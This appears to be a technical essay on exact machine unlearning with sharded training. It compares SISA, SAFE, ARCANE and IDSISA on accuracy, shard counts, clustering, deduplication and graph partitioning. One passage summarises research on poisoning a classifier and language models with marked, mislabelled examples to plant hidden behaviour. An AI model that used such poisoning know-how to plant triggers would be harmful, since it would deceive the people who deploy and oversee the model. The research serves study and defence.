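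Their remedy is to add noise to the system's answers so that they reveal little about the random choices made in training. This applies differential privacy to the shuffle instead of to the records. They prove a guarantee, but concede that its constants are too weak to be useful in most realistic settings. Each answer also uses up part of a fixed privacy budget, and the developer has to retrain in full when the budget runs out. With a total budget of ε = 0.5, the largest the theorem allows, 0.01 used per answer and δ = 10⁻⁶, their formula permits only 22 answers between full retrainings. In their experiments, modest noise in the training gradients defeated the attack with a small loss of accuracy, though without a useful guarantee.

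Five years later, Cianfarani and Cohen note that definitions that ignore this problem remain popular. For example, *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) covers requests from single users and whole organisations but assumes that they are independent of the released models. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) tests dependent requests. After each release, a rule uses the released model to pick which of two random candidate records to delete, and the average errors still shrank as the dataset grew. This is much milder than deleting everything the model gets right, so the result provides little evidence about a determined group.

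Deterministic training avoids the problem. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) proves that if the model after each removal is exactly the one the training rule would produce from the remaining data, the result matches retraining even when requesters choose deletions after seeing earlier models. A developer of a partitioned system could come close to this by assigning records to shards with a fixed rule, such as by source website, and fixing every random seed in advance. The fixed rule alone isn't enough, because someone could still choose deletions according to which constituent models happened to train well. Training also has to be repeatable bit for bit, which is hard on parallel hardware. Otherwise, the developer can occasionally retrain everything with a fresh shuffle, which removes the accumulated dependence but requires a full training run.

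## Choosing the number of shards without losing too much accuracy

With more shards, each removal requires less retraining, but each constituent model learns from fewer records and makes more mistakes. Combining the models' predictions corrects some of these mistakes, and the number corrected depends on what causes them.

### What voting can and cannot recover

Suppose a developer trains 21 constituents to tell harmless moles from cancerous ones. Each has a 60% chance of classifying a particular photo correctly, depending on which training photos landed in its shard. The shards don't overlap and the constituents exchange nothing, so their mistakes on that photo are independent, and the majority is right about 83% of the time. On a harder photo, where each constituent has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 17% of the time. Voting therefore corrects mistakes that come from an unlucky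 shard, but it makes a wrong answer more likely when most shards of that size would produce the same mistake.

Averaging the constituents' scores works similarly and is easier to analyse. Leaving aside noise in the labels, the expected squared error of one constituent trained on m records is

b(m)² + v(m)

The bias b(m) is the gap between the ideal score and the average score over many possible shards of m records. The variance v(m) measures how much the score changes from one shard to another. Averaging S independent constituents gives

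b(m)² + v(m)/S

Splitting N records evenly among S shards leaves m = N/S records for each model. The variance of a model trained on m records, v(m), often falls in proportion to 1/m, in which case v(N/S) = S·v(N). Averaging the S models divides this by S, giving v(N), the same variance as a single model trained on all N records. Averaging does not reduce the bias, which stays at the level of a model trained on N/S records.

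The table below illustrates this for 100,000 photos with invented power-law learning curves, b(m)² = 1/√m and v(m) = 100/m. Errors are in thousandths.

| Shards | Photos per shard | Squared bias | Variance of one constituent | Error of one constituent | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 14.1 | 20.0 | 34.1 | 15.1 |
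| 100 | 1,000 | 31.6 | 100.0 | 131.6 | 32.6 |

With 20 shards, averaging removes more than half of a constituent model's error, but the system still has 3.6 times the error of a single model trained on all the data. Almost all of the remaining error is bias.

The accuracy lost to sharding therefore depends on how quickly bias falls as the data grows. Linear regression has no bias if the true relationship is linear, so a developer can average regressions from separate shards with little loss of accuracy, as long as each shard has many more records than features. A vision network trained from random weights is at the other extreme, because it needs many examples before it learns any useful features.

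### How much accuracy SISA lost

In the original SISA experiments by Bourtoule and colleagues, 20 shards reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points on two simple tasks, Purchase and SVHN. With more than 20 shards, accuracy fell by more than five points even on simple tasks. On ImageNet, a single network chose the right class 76.15% of the time, and sharding reduced this by 18.76 points on average, to about 57%.

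They attribute the difference mainly to the number of examples per class in each shard. With 20 shards, each shard has about 6,250 examples per class for Purchase and 3,000 for SVHN, but only 64 for ImageNet. Results on Mini-ImageNet support this explanation. It has a tenth of ImageNet's classes and a tenth of its photos, so the number of photos per class is the same, and accuracy fell by 16.7 points with 20 shards. On ImageNet, top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as right if the true class is among the five highest-scoring ones, fell by 19.45 points.

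The number of examples per class doesn't fully explain how much accuracy sharding loses, because some classes are harder to tell apart than others. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small photos, and splitting it into ten shards leaves 500 examples per class in each shard. In experiments by S K and colleagues, ordinary SISA reached 83.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 93.4% for a single model retrained on all the remaining data. A developer relying on the simple tasks in the 2019 paper would have expected a much smaller loss.

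The way the developer combines predictions matters less. Averaging the constituents' full vectors of class probabilities keeps the second and third choices that a vote over labels discards. On ImageNet, Bourtoule and colleagues gained 1.68 points of top-1 accuracy and 4.37 points of top-5 accuracy this way, but a top-5 gap of 11.77 points remained. On Purchase and SVHN the choice made no significant difference. The illustration above suggests that the gains are limited because no way of averaging can supply features that none of the constituents learned. The constituents also share one architecture and one set of training settings, whereas ensembles usually benefit from combining different kinds of models.

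Slicing, by contrast, does not reduce accuracy if the developer adjusts the training time. Early stages use only a few slices, so a sliced model needs more passes over its data to do the same amount of training. With R slices, the developer multiplies the number of passes by 2R/(R + 1), which is close to two when R is large. With this adjustment, Bourtoule and colleagues found that sliced and unsliced models reached the same accuracy.

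"Machine Unlearning" also compares SISA with the much simpler plan of training one model on a single shard and ignoring the rest of the data. This requires even less retraining, because most withdrawn records were never in that model's training data. SISA was consistently more accurate, so voting does recover some accuracy. The comparison is worth repeating on any new dataset, because 20 constituents that barely beat one aren't worth running.

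### Starting from a pretrained model

A pretrained base reduces the bias because the constituents no longer have to learn general features from their own shards. With such a base, Bourtoule and colleagues came within about four points of a single model's top-1 accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, and within one point of its top-5 accuracy. Their introduction gives a smaller gap of about two points for complex tasks. S K and colleagues also split CIFAR-100 into ten shards, apparently without a pretrained base, and reached only about 21% accuracy. Each of their constituents had about 50 examples per class.

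In *SAFE*, Dukler, Bowman and colleagues froze a large image encoder pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a bigger version of ImageNet, and trained only a small adapter on each shard. On CIFAR-100, their version of SISA reached 84.0% accuracy with eight shards, slightly better than the 83.1% of a single adapter trained on all the data. With 256 shards, when each adapter trained on about two photos per class, accuracy was still 77.6%.

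The table compares these results. The CIFAR-100 rows have the fewest examples per class and some of the smallest losses.

| Task | Shards | Examples per class per shard | Pretrained base | Accuracy lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 20 | 6,250 | No | Under 2 points | Bourtoule and colleagues |
| SVHN | 20 | 3,000 | No | Under 2 points | Bourtoule and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 500 | No | About 10 points | S K and colleagues |
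| ImageNet | 20 | 64 | No | 19.45 points (top-5) | Bourtoule and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 50 | Yes | About 4 points | Bourtoule and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 63 | Yes | None | Dukler and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 | 2 | Yes | 5.5 points | Dukler and colleagues |

The pretrained encoder helps much less when the new task doesn't resemble its training data. On Stanford Cars, where the classifier must name the model of a car, Dukler and colleagues saw SISA's accuracy fall from 75.7% unsharded to 55.8% with eight shards and 7.0% with 256. On Stanford Dogs, a dataset of dog breeds, accuracy fell from 87.9% unsharded to 79.8% with 256 shards. They suggest that when the new data resembles the pretraining data, the encoder already contains what the shards would otherwise have to learn from one another.

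Starting from a pretrained encoder also weakens the removal guarantee, which doesn't cover the encoder. The photos in Stanford Dogs come from ImageNet, so the encoder has probably been trained on many of them. A developer who sees almost no accuracy loss from sharding should check whether the encoder was already trained on data that people might withdraw.

Small models on frozen features can tolerate many shards. In *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics*, going from 5 shards to 200 lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points on Adult, 1.4 on Covertype and 2.2 on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The drops are small partly because small models gain little from more data, which can hide how much a larger model would gain from bigger shards. On Covertype, the same paper compares a linear model with a three-layer network trained on various fractions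 of the data. With 0.5% of the data, the share in one of 200 shards, the network was 0.65 points better. With 5%, the share in one of 20 shards, it was 10.74 points better. A developer who tests only the linear model would conclude that using 200 shards loses little accuracy, when fewer shards would have allowed a much better model.

With a frozen base, the developer may not need shards. The paper also tests ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights, on frozen text features. Because this model is linear, the developer can delete a record by subtracting its contribution. Ridge regression reached 89.5% accuracy on AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, and 83.7% on SST-2, compared with 89.5% and 83.5% for SISA with five shards. Sharding is useful only when the part of the model that learns from private data is too complex for subtraction.

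### Groups too small to go round

Average accuracy can be high even when accuracy on a small group is very low. Suppose ten of the 100,000 photos show a rare skin disease and the developer uses 20 random shards. On average, the ten photos fall in only about eight shards, so about 12 constituent models (60%) train on no examples of the disease. Of the other eight, about six train on one example and about two train on more than one.

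The 12 constituents that never saw the disease cannot predict it. If they split their votes among several other diseases, the remaining eight can still win. But if all 12 pick the same common rash, the rare disease is outvoted even if the other eight are all right. Averaging scores helps only if those eight are much more confident than the 12. If the disease is equally rare in the test photos, misclassifying every case lowers overall accuracy by only 0.01 points, so the developer will not notice without measuring accuracy on that disease separately.

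Koch and Soll (2023), in *No Matter How You Slice It*, tested SISA on datasets with unequal class sizes. They found that most of the accuracy loss falls on minority classes, and that standard techniques for unbalanced data don't close the gap. When one class was ten times as common as another, a single shard with more balanced classes outperformed the full SISA system while saving as much retraining, although SISA had outperformed the single-shard approach on balanced data.

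*To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) reports less worrying results on fairness between groups. On three datasets, initial training with SISA did not consistently make predictions less fair. When deletions were unevenly distributed, SISA's predictions were fairer than those of a single retrained model. The two findings are compatible because fairness measures compare groups with each other, so a system that does equally badly for all of them can still score as fair.

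Removals can also unbalance the classes within shards. S K and colleagues removed 1,000 positive film reviews from a ten-shard classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy on positive reviews fell well below 50%, worse than guessing, both with ordinary SISA and with their own method. They attribute the drop to class imbalance within the shards. Imbalance can't fully explain it, since 1,000 reviews are only about 4% of the positive ones in the dataset, but the result is a good reason to test each class again after every removal.

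The developer can split each class evenly across the shards instead of assigning records at random. With 20 shards, this gives every shard at least one example of any class that has 20 or more, though a constituent learns very little from one example. Putting all of a class's examples in one shard gives that constituent more to learn from, but the other 19 then outvote it. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) reports that keeping each class in a single shard, which makes a whole class easier to remove, lowered accuracy from 81.67% without sharding to 67.21% with two shards and 56.23% with three. Replaying some data from other shards and learning which constituent to rely on recovered part of the loss, but both techniques weaken the isolation between shards.

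### Letting shards share some data

Bourtoule and colleagues suggested copying some records into several shards but did not specify which ones. Dukler and colleagues developed a systematic version of this idea called SAFE (Synergy Aware Forgetting Ensemble). They represent the shards as points in a graph, where an arrow from shard A to shard B means that constituent A also trains on the data in shard B. When someone withdraws a record from B, the developer retrains constituent B and every constituent whose shard has an arrow to B. The removal is still exact because the developer retrains every model that learned from the record.

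The pattern of arrows determines how much data the developer has to go back over after a removal. If each shard points to d others at random, about d constituents have used the withdrawn record, and each of them also trained on d other shards. The total is roughly d² shards' worth of data, or about 100 shards when d = 10. If the developer instead divides the shards into closed groups of d, whose members all use one another's data, the total is only d shards' worth, or 10 when d = 10.

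This calculation counts each record once, although all d constituents in the group train on it. That is reasonable for SAFE because its constituents are small adapters on a shared frozen encoder. The developer computes the encoder's output for each photo once and trains all the adapters in one pass, which took under ten minutes on a single GPU for hundreds of shards. If the constituents were full networks, the developer would have to train each one separately, and grouping would no longer avoid the d² growth.

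A shard whose records nobody is likely to withdraw, such as synthetic or carefully vetted data, can have arrows from every other shard. It improves all the constituents without adding to the expected retraining. It serves the same purpose as a public base model and has the same weakness, which is that every constituent must be retrained if someone does withdraw data from it.

SAFE also changes which photos are grouped together. CIFAR-100 has 500 training photos in each of its 100 classes, so if a developer split it into 64 ordinary SISA shards, each shard would hold about eight photos of every class. With SAFE, the developer could split the photos into four balanced portions, then divide the classes in each portion among 16 groups. Each group would hold about six classes, with 125 photos of each. The groups are the same size as the SISA shards, so a removal involves the same amount of data,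 but each adapter trains on many more examples of each class it has to recognise.

When each constituent trains on only some of the classes, ordinary voting would fail because most constituents would never have seen the right class. Dukler and colleagues avoid this by training a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class in a group. The final score for a class is the average over only the classifiers trained on it, so groups without the class don't lower its score. The approach should help rare classes too, although they did not test unbalanced data.

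Finally, they add a prototype classifier, which averages the encoder's features for each class and assigns a new photo to the class with the most similar average. The developer can delete a photo from an average by subtracting its features. The prototype classifier gets more weight when the groups are small and almost none when each has many hundreds of photos.

The table gives the average accuracy over seven image datasets. A single adapter trained on all the data reached 85.0%, and the prototype classifier alone reached 77.0%.

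| Method | 8 shards | 64 shards | 256 shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SISA | 81.4% | 68.5% | 63.3% |
| SISA with prototypes | 81.4% | 69.3% | 73.8% |
| SAFE | 82.8% | 79.4% | 77.6% |

At 256 shards, SAFE is about 14 points more accurate than SISA, and Dukler and colleagues emphasise this gap. Adding prototypes to SISA gains 10.5 of those points, so SAFE's new grouping accounts for less than four. The comparison also slightly favours SAFE, because Dukler and colleagues tried several groupings at each shard count and reported the best.

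At 256 shards, SAFE is only 0.6 points more accurate than the prototypes alone, and that lead comes entirely from CIFAR-100. On the other six datasets, the prototypes average 77.9% and SAFE 77.1%. A developer who needs that many shards could therefore skip training the adapters and keep only the class averages, which also makes deletion almost instant. SAFE is most useful in the middle of the range. At 64 shards, it beats SISA by about 11 points and the prototypes by more than two.

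Dukler and colleagues also tested data from separate sources. They took 6,300 images each from clip art, sketches, photographs and paintings, all showing the same 126 kinds of object, and divided them into 64 shards. Ordinary SISA reached 67.9% accuracy when each shard came from one source and 70.0% when the shards mixed all four. SAFE reached 73.4% and 76.1%. Separating the sources lowered accuracy by two to three points, a modest loss if one of them is likely to withdraw, because the developer could then drop its 16 shards.

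In a variant called SAFE-DP, adapters learn from the other shards in their group only under differential privacy. The developer can then handle several removals from a group before having to retrain all of it. On Stanford Cars, a version that allowed eight removals reached 51.0% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for ordinary SAFE and 55.8% for ordinary SISA, both with eight shards. Because SAFE-DP is less accurate than SISA here and its removal is only approximate, it seems hard to justify unless retraining is very slow.

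### Speech, sensor logs and language models

Most of the evidence comes from images, but Kurt, Cakir and Polat tested SISA on two tabular datasets and ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds, as well as on medical images of the eye. They found that SISA kept its accuracy on large, well-structured datasets and gave uneven results on more complex or irregular ones. ESC-50 has only 40 clips in each of its 50 classes, so splitting it into 20 shards would leave an average of two clips per class in each shard.

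Running every constituent for every query also makes a partitioned system slow. *Towards Machine Unlearning for Paralinguistic Speech Processing* (2025), which studies tasks that depend on how people speak as well as what they say, proposes SISA++. This method averages the constituents' weights into one model, so a query takes no longer than with a single network. After a removal, the developer retrains the affected constituent and averages again, so the guarantee is unaffected. For a linear model, averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the scores. For neural networks, averaging the weights usually works only if the constituents start from the same weights, because networks that start from different random weights can learn the same features in different places. A pretrained base helps here too, because it gives the constituents the same starting weights.

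Large language models are the hardest case. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, concludes that methods like SISA are rarely practical here because they need special training pipelines and much more storage. A developer with 20 shards would have to store 20 complete models and run all of them to produce each token. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues avoid most of this by sharing one frozen base model and training only adapters on each shard, but the guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data, which is usually a tiny part of what the model has learned from.

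### Estimating the loss before training everything

The number of shards should be well above the number of records that people are likely to withdraw at once, but the number of examples in the smallest important class sets an upper limit. If no number of shards meets both conditions, the developer has to accept more retraining, find a better base model or share data between shards.

A developer can run a small trial to estimate how much accuracy would be lost with a given number of shards. For 20 shards, the developer splits the data into 20 but trains constituents on only five of them, then measures on test data both the average squared error of a single constituent and the squared error of the five constituents' averaged scores. By the formula above, these two errors differ by v(1 − 1/5), which gives the variance v. Subtracting v from the single-constituent error leaves the part that averaging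 cannot remove, and adding v/20 to that part predicts the error of the full system. With the invented numbers from the earlier illustration, the two errors would be 34.1 and 18.1, so the variance is 20.0, the remainder is 14.1, and the predicted error for 20 shards is 15.1, as in the table.

The trial takes a quarter of the full training run, and the developer can keep the five constituents if the result is good enough. They should repeat the calculation for each class and group that matters, since the average will hide poor accuracy on the rare ones. Shard counts on either side of the chosen one are also worth trying. With *MobText-SISA*, eight shards gave anomalous results while nearby numbers did not, possibly because some constituents stopped training too early or the method grouped the records badly.

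## Testing whether the data can be grouped, and choosing random or clustered shards

After choosing the number of shards, a developer must decide which records go into each. Assigning records at random scatters those from one person or website across shards, and grouping them helps only if the groups are separate. Before the full training run, four checks can show whether they are. Testing the clusters and counting copies require no training, so the developer should do those before training pilot models or building a router.

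### Whether the clusters are stable

Some data comes with group labels, such as the source website or country. Otherwise the developer has to find the groups, usually by turning each record into a vector with an encoder and running k-means. This algorithm places k centres among the vectors and assigns each record to the nearest one. It returns k clusters even when the data has no natural groups, so the clusters alone are not evidence that groups exist.

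A better test is to run the clustering several times, each time with different starting centres and a random tenth of the records left out, and check whether the same records end up together. The adjusted Rand index measures this. It counts the pairs of records that are together in both clusterings or apart in both, and corrects for chance, so identical clusterings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. If the score is low, the groups depend mostly on where the algorithm started, and the developer may as well use random shards.

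The silhouette score measures how far apart the clusters are, though a second clustering run might still draw them differently. If a record's mean distance to the rest of its own cluster is a, and its mean distance to the nearest other cluster is b, its score is (b − a)/max(a, b). A record with a = 2 and b = 8 scores 0.75, and one with a = 5 and b = 6 scores 0.17. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), which sorts a forget set into topics, picks the number of clusters with the highest average score.

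The best number of clusters may also differ from the number of shards. In IDSISA, S K and colleagues set the number of k-means clusters equal to the number of shards. If the data has seven clear clusters and the developer wants 20 shards, it is safer to keep the seven clusters and split each one at random to make the shards.

The developer can also paraphrase a few hundred records and check whether the paraphrases land in the same clusters as the originals. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) ran a similar check on questions and answers, and its clustering consistently put paraphrases under the same topic although their lengths varied widely. If paraphrases land in different clusters, the encoder is probably responding to style or length more than to content.

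Clusters computed from the training data weaken exact unlearning, as the grouping in IDSISA does. Dukler and colleagues note that a data-dependent grouping may need differential privacy to stop it leaking information. S K and colleagues describe a private version of their clustering but do not test it. A simpler solution is to compute the centres from public data with a public encoder and assign each private record to the nearest centre. Deleting one record then never moves another, unless the developer also shifts records between shards to even out their sizes. For graphs, homophily gives a comparable early test.

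### Copies in other groups

Stable clusters don't help much if the same material appears in several of them. Suppose, as an illustration, that a developer has 20 equal shards and has put each removal unit in a single shard, but 30% of the units also have copies in five other shards. A removal affects one shard 70% of the time and six shards 30% of the time, which averages

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.5 shards

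The average removal therefore requires retraining on 12.5% of the data instead of 5%. In general, if a share p of units have copies in c other shards, the average removal affects (1 + pc)/S of the data. If the affected shards are spread evenly, a batch of five removals affects about 49% of the shards, compared with 23% without copies.

Copies are common in web data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes preparing the training data for an open language model. Exact matching marked 67% of 38.7 billion web documents as duplicates, and a search for near-identical pages marked 23% of the rest. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes another open model, reports about 17% exact duplicates. The rate also varied among older datasets. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found near-duplicates in 3.04% of C4, a large web collection, and 13.63% of RealNews, a collection of news articles, but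 only 0.39% of a Wikipedia dataset.

The overall duplication rate can mislead, because only copies in different shards add to the retraining. A search of *MathPile* (2023), a collection of mathematical text, found 83,716 duplicates within its Wikipedia portion, mostly old versions of the same pages, but only one duplicated question between sources. A developer who gave each source its own shard could ignore nearly all of these copies. Similarly, *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) counted 139 million duplicate documents in The Pile, a training dataset, but The Pile's creators had deliberately repeated some of its sources.

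MinHash, the usual tool for finding near-duplicates, can miss a short document copied into a long one. It estimates the number of short word sequences two documents share, divided by the number that appear in either. If a book of 5,000 such sequences reprints a newspaper article of 500, the ratio is only 0.1, far below the usual threshold of 0.8. MinHash removed 0.225% of *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918. A later check found that 180 of 2,944 sampled test documents, about 6%, were at least half contained in the training data. Containment is the better measure for data removal, since the reprinted article still influences a model trained on the book.

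Neither measure detects translations, summaries or text that another model generated from the original. *Data Duplication* (2025) shows that someone could also deliberately create near-duplicates that are close to the original in a model's internal features but look different to a person. Removing one could then leave the other in the training set.

The developer can delete the copies before training or put all copies of a work in one shard. Putting copies together can go wrong when boilerplate links unrelated documents. The largest near-duplicate clusters in *K2-V2* were mostly templated text such as disclaimers and terms and conditions, and C4 had one cluster of 250,933 documents. The developer should strip such text first, or a shared legal notice could put thousands of websites in the same shard.

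Xia, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Edge Unlearning is Not "on Edge"!* that when two users supply the same data, a developer should treat each copy as belonging to the user who supplied it, so that one user's withdrawal requires no retraining on the other's shard. This seems right when two tourists upload nearly identical pictures of a bridge, but not when a friend has uploaded a portrait of the person who is withdrawing.

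### A pilot with two groups

Even if the groups are stable and share few copies, the developer still needs to know what each group loses by training alone. A small pilot with sketches and paintings, for example, needs four models, all tested on new sketches and new paintings: one trained on 5,000 sketches, one on 5,000 paintings, one on 2,500 of each, and one on all 10,000 images.

The first three models have training sets of equal size, so comparing them shows the effect of mixing separately from the effect of more data. If the mixed model does as well on sketches as the one trained only on sketches, its 2,500 paintings were as useful for that task as the 2,500 sketches they replaced. Comparing the separate models with the one trained on all 10,000 images shows how much accuracy the developer loses by keeping the groups apart.

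Dukler and colleagues compared mixed-style shards with single-style shards on clip art, sketches, photographs and paintings. The mixed shards did better on every style, with gains ranging from 1.6 points for photographs to 2.8 points for sketches. The researchers use the term "synergistic information" for what a model can learn from two records together but not from either alone, which is lost when the records are trained on separately.

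Some grouping can still help. On MIT-67, a dataset of indoor scenes, Dukler and colleagues kept the amount of retraining per removal fixed and varied how many classes each group of shards contained. Including every class in each group was never the best choice. Narrower groups improved accuracy by more than 15% in some cases, but accuracy fell again when the groups became very narrow. The gain relied on SAFE's separate yes-or-no classifier for each class, so ordinary voting between shards would probably not show the same improvement.

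A pilot with two groups can't predict what happens when all the groups train together, because the effects of data do not simply add up. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on some images that carried a marker and a wrong label. When they put the marker on digits of other kinds, the classifier gave the wrong label only 9.8% of the time. After they added thousands of correctly labelled images without the marker to the training data, the rate rose to 60.5%. They also found that hidden behaviour in language models was strongest when poisoned examples made up an intermediate share of the data, and almost absent when the examples were all poisoned or all clean.

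Their explanation uses a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the marker and the task always occur together, so training can't separate their effects and mostly links the odd behaviour to the task. Clean examples of the same task show that the task alone doesn't produce the behaviour, so training links it to the marker instead.

A source that looks harmless when a developer tests it alone could do harm in a random shard, where it trains beside clean data of the same kind. The harm might never appear if the source had its own shard. A source's influence can also change when another source withdraws, so a developer should not rely on a single measurement. Clarke and colleagues found the strongest effect when clean and poisoned examples closely matched in task and format, so pairs of similar groups are the most useful to pilot first. The developer should also train at least one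 pilot on samples from all the groups in their expected proportions.

### Sending each query to the right group

With clustered shards, each constituent model knows its own group well and the others badly, so the system needs a router to choose which constituent answers. Suppose the right constituent is correct 90% of the time, a wrong one 40% of the time, and a system of random shards 80% of the time. If the router picks the right constituent with probability r, clustered shards do better when

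90r + 40(1 − r) > 80

which means that r must be above 80%. A router that is right 85% of the time would give 82.5% accuracy, a gain of only 2.5 points.

The required accuracy depends heavily on how badly a wrong constituent does, as these invented numbers show.

| Right constituent | Wrong constituent | Random shards | Routing accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 40% | 80% | 80% |
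| 90% | 10% | 80% | 87.5% |
| 85% | 40% | 80% | 88.9% |

The two-group pilot supplies rough values for the first two columns, since it tests a sketch-trained model on both sketches and paintings. The third must come from a vote or average over several random constituents, because the mixed pilot model alone would understate it. The formula also assumes that misrouted queries are typical, but they are more likely to be borderline cases, such as a painting that looks like a sketch. The wrong constituent may handle those better than its average accuracy suggests. If possible, the developer should run the router and the pilot constituents together on real queries and measure the final accuracy directly.

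*LegoNet* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2022) keeps one fixed encoder with many small adapters and averages the few adapters most relevant to each query. This reduces the risk of misrouting because the right adapter only has to be among those few. A router that learns from private data needs unlearning too, so it is safer to route by a known fact, such as the user's website. The same reasoning applies to language models built from separately trained experts.

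### How clustered shards have done against random ones

Few studies outside graphs compare random and clustered shards directly, and those that do use clusters in different ways. *MobText-SISA* clusters similar records, then distributes each cluster across the shards, one record at a time. Its data covers 5,193 trips by taxis that carry elderly and disabled people in Japan, with passenger details and free-text notes, and the task is to predict how long a pickup takes. With 2 to 16 shards, this method made smaller errors than random assignment, and retraining usually took slightly fewer passes over the data. If incoherent clusters contributed to its anomaly at eight shards, a stability check might have caught them before training.

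This is evidence for balanced shards, but it is little evidence for or against putting each cluster in its own shard. Balanced shards also don't reduce retraining when one passenger withdraws, because that person's similar weekly trips end up in different shards.

IDSISA puts similar records together, but the detailed results are much less favourable than the paper's headline figures of two to five affected shards out of ten. Removing the large carnivores (bears, leopards, lions, tigers and wolves) from CIFAR-100 affected seven shards. Removing 1,000 positive film reviews affected eight, and so did removing 500 scattered images from CIFAR-10. With random shards, all ten had to be retrained in each case, so clustering avoided retraining two or three.

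S K and colleagues also tested the clustering without distillation, by removing every cat from CIFAR-10. Removal time fell from 86.7 minutes to 84.3, and accuracy on the remaining classes rose from 83.2% to 83.8%. According to the paper, this request affects two or three shards, but retraining three shards instead of ten should save far more than 3% of the time unless the shards retrain in parallel. With distillation, the request to remove scattered data took 29% less time than SISA, although clustering should help less with scattered deletions. I would not rely on these timings. Repeated removals are worse because distillation passes information between shards. In a sequence of eight requests designed to stress the method, two required retraining all ten shards.

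The most extreme form of grouping puts one class in each shard, but ordinary classifiers can't be trained on a single class. *ARCANE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead trains each constituent to map its own class close to a reference point. Each constituent then measures how far a new photo falls from its point, and the photo is assigned to the class with the smallest distance. This needs no separate router, but the distances have to be comparable between constituents that were trained separately.

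On 30 classes from ImageNet, a single network reached 89.70% accuracy, ARCANE 85.36% and SISA 82.04%. Removing one photo was 68 times faster than full retraining with ARCANE and 15 times faster with SISA, but ARCANE had 30 shards and SISA ten, so much of the difference in speed comes from shard size. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, ARCANE had ten shards and SISA 50. ARCANE was more accurate, at 94.65% against 93.32%, but SISA's removal was about 2.5 times as fast. Neither comparison isolates the effect of grouping by class, although ARCANE's better accuracy with smaller shards on ImageNet is some evidence for it.

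Yan and colleagues also keep only the most informative tenth of the digits, which made removal 2,891 times faster than full retraining. If a withdrawn digit is outside that tenth, they retrain nothing. They call this exact because the selection is part of the training procedure. But the withdrawn digit helped determine which others were selected, so meeting the equal-distribution definition would also require repeating the selection.

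The gains from class shards depend on each removal staying within a class, but one person's photos usually span several. Xia and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated users, who each held a different mix of images and sometimes asked to delete some of them. They compared shards grouped by user, at random and by class, keeping the rest of their system the same. Going from one shard to 16 lowered accuracy, relative to its starting value, by 16.94% with user shards, 23.00% with random shards and 45.08% with class shards. As they added shards, the number of records to retrain on fell with user shards but rose with the other two groupings, which scattered each user's images across shards.

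Xia and colleagues also ran a version of ARCANE on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy fell from 70.13% with one shard to 10.00% with 16, which is no better than guessing. Yan and colleagues saw no such drop. The likeliest explanation is that ARCANE depends on its one-class models and that ordinary classifiers with a majority vote can't replace them, though Xia and colleagues don't test this. User shards were also more accurate than random ones, which is odd because random shards should represent the data at least as well. With about six users in each of 16 shards, the user shards were probably fairly mixed too, so I take the result as evidence that grouping by user reduces accuracy only slightly, not that it improves accuracy.

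Sharding by user puts each user's records in one shard, regardless of similarity, and keeps the shards roughly equal in size. For most removal requests from individuals, this is a better starting point than clustering or scattering single records, because each removal affects one shard and each shard still holds a mix of people. It requires a record of who supplied what, and each user's data must be small compared with a shard.

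Assigning whole users at random does not protect against people who choose deletions after seeing the model. Gupta and colleagues' proof for that case requires drawing each shard independently, so one user may be in several shards or none. With 20 shards that each take a random twentieth of the users, about 36% of users would be in no shard, and their data would go unused.

Clustering by content is worth trying when the removal unit has no recorded owner, as with a topic or a work that circulates in unattributed copies. The developer then has no list of which records belong together and has to use the clusters instead. A large website with its own subject is better suited to a dedicated shard, since its records are already labelled and the system can route users by the page they are on.

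## Partitioning a graph when linked nodes depend on each other

Sharding by user works when a model can learn from one person's records without using anyone else's. Graph data doesn't allow this. In a citation network, for example, the nodes are papers and the links are citations. A model that predicts a paper's field uses the neighbouring papers as well as the paper's own words. If two linked papers are in different shards, the developer has to cut the link to keep the shards isolated.

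### What a cut link removes

Graph neural networks, the usual models for such data, work by message passing. Each node starts with a vector of features, such as a list of the keywords in a paper. In every layer, the network combines the vectors of a node's neighbours into one message and uses it to update the node's own vector:

m_u = Φ({h_v : v ∈ N(u)})

h_u ← Ψ(h_u, m_u)

Here h_u is the vector of node u, N(u) is the set of its neighbours, Φ is the rule for combining them, and Ψ is an update with trained weights. The common networks differ mainly in Φ. GIN adds the neighbours' vectors, GraphSAGE averages them, and GAT takes an average with learned weights. GCN divides each neighbour's vector by √(d_u d_v), where d_u and d_v are the numbers of links the two nodes have, and adds the results. After two layers, a node's vector depends on every node within two links of it.

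Splitting a graph into shards gives each constituent model fewer nodes and also removes part of each node's input, whereas photos split this way stay intact. Cora, a small citation network and a standard test case, has 2,708 papers and 5,429 citations. With 80% of the papers in the training set, about 3,500 citations join two training papers, and a random split into 20 shards keeps about one in 20 of those. Each shard then has 108 papers and about nine citations, so most papers have no neighbours left. A chain of two citations stays intact only if all three papers land in the same shard, which happens about one time in 400.

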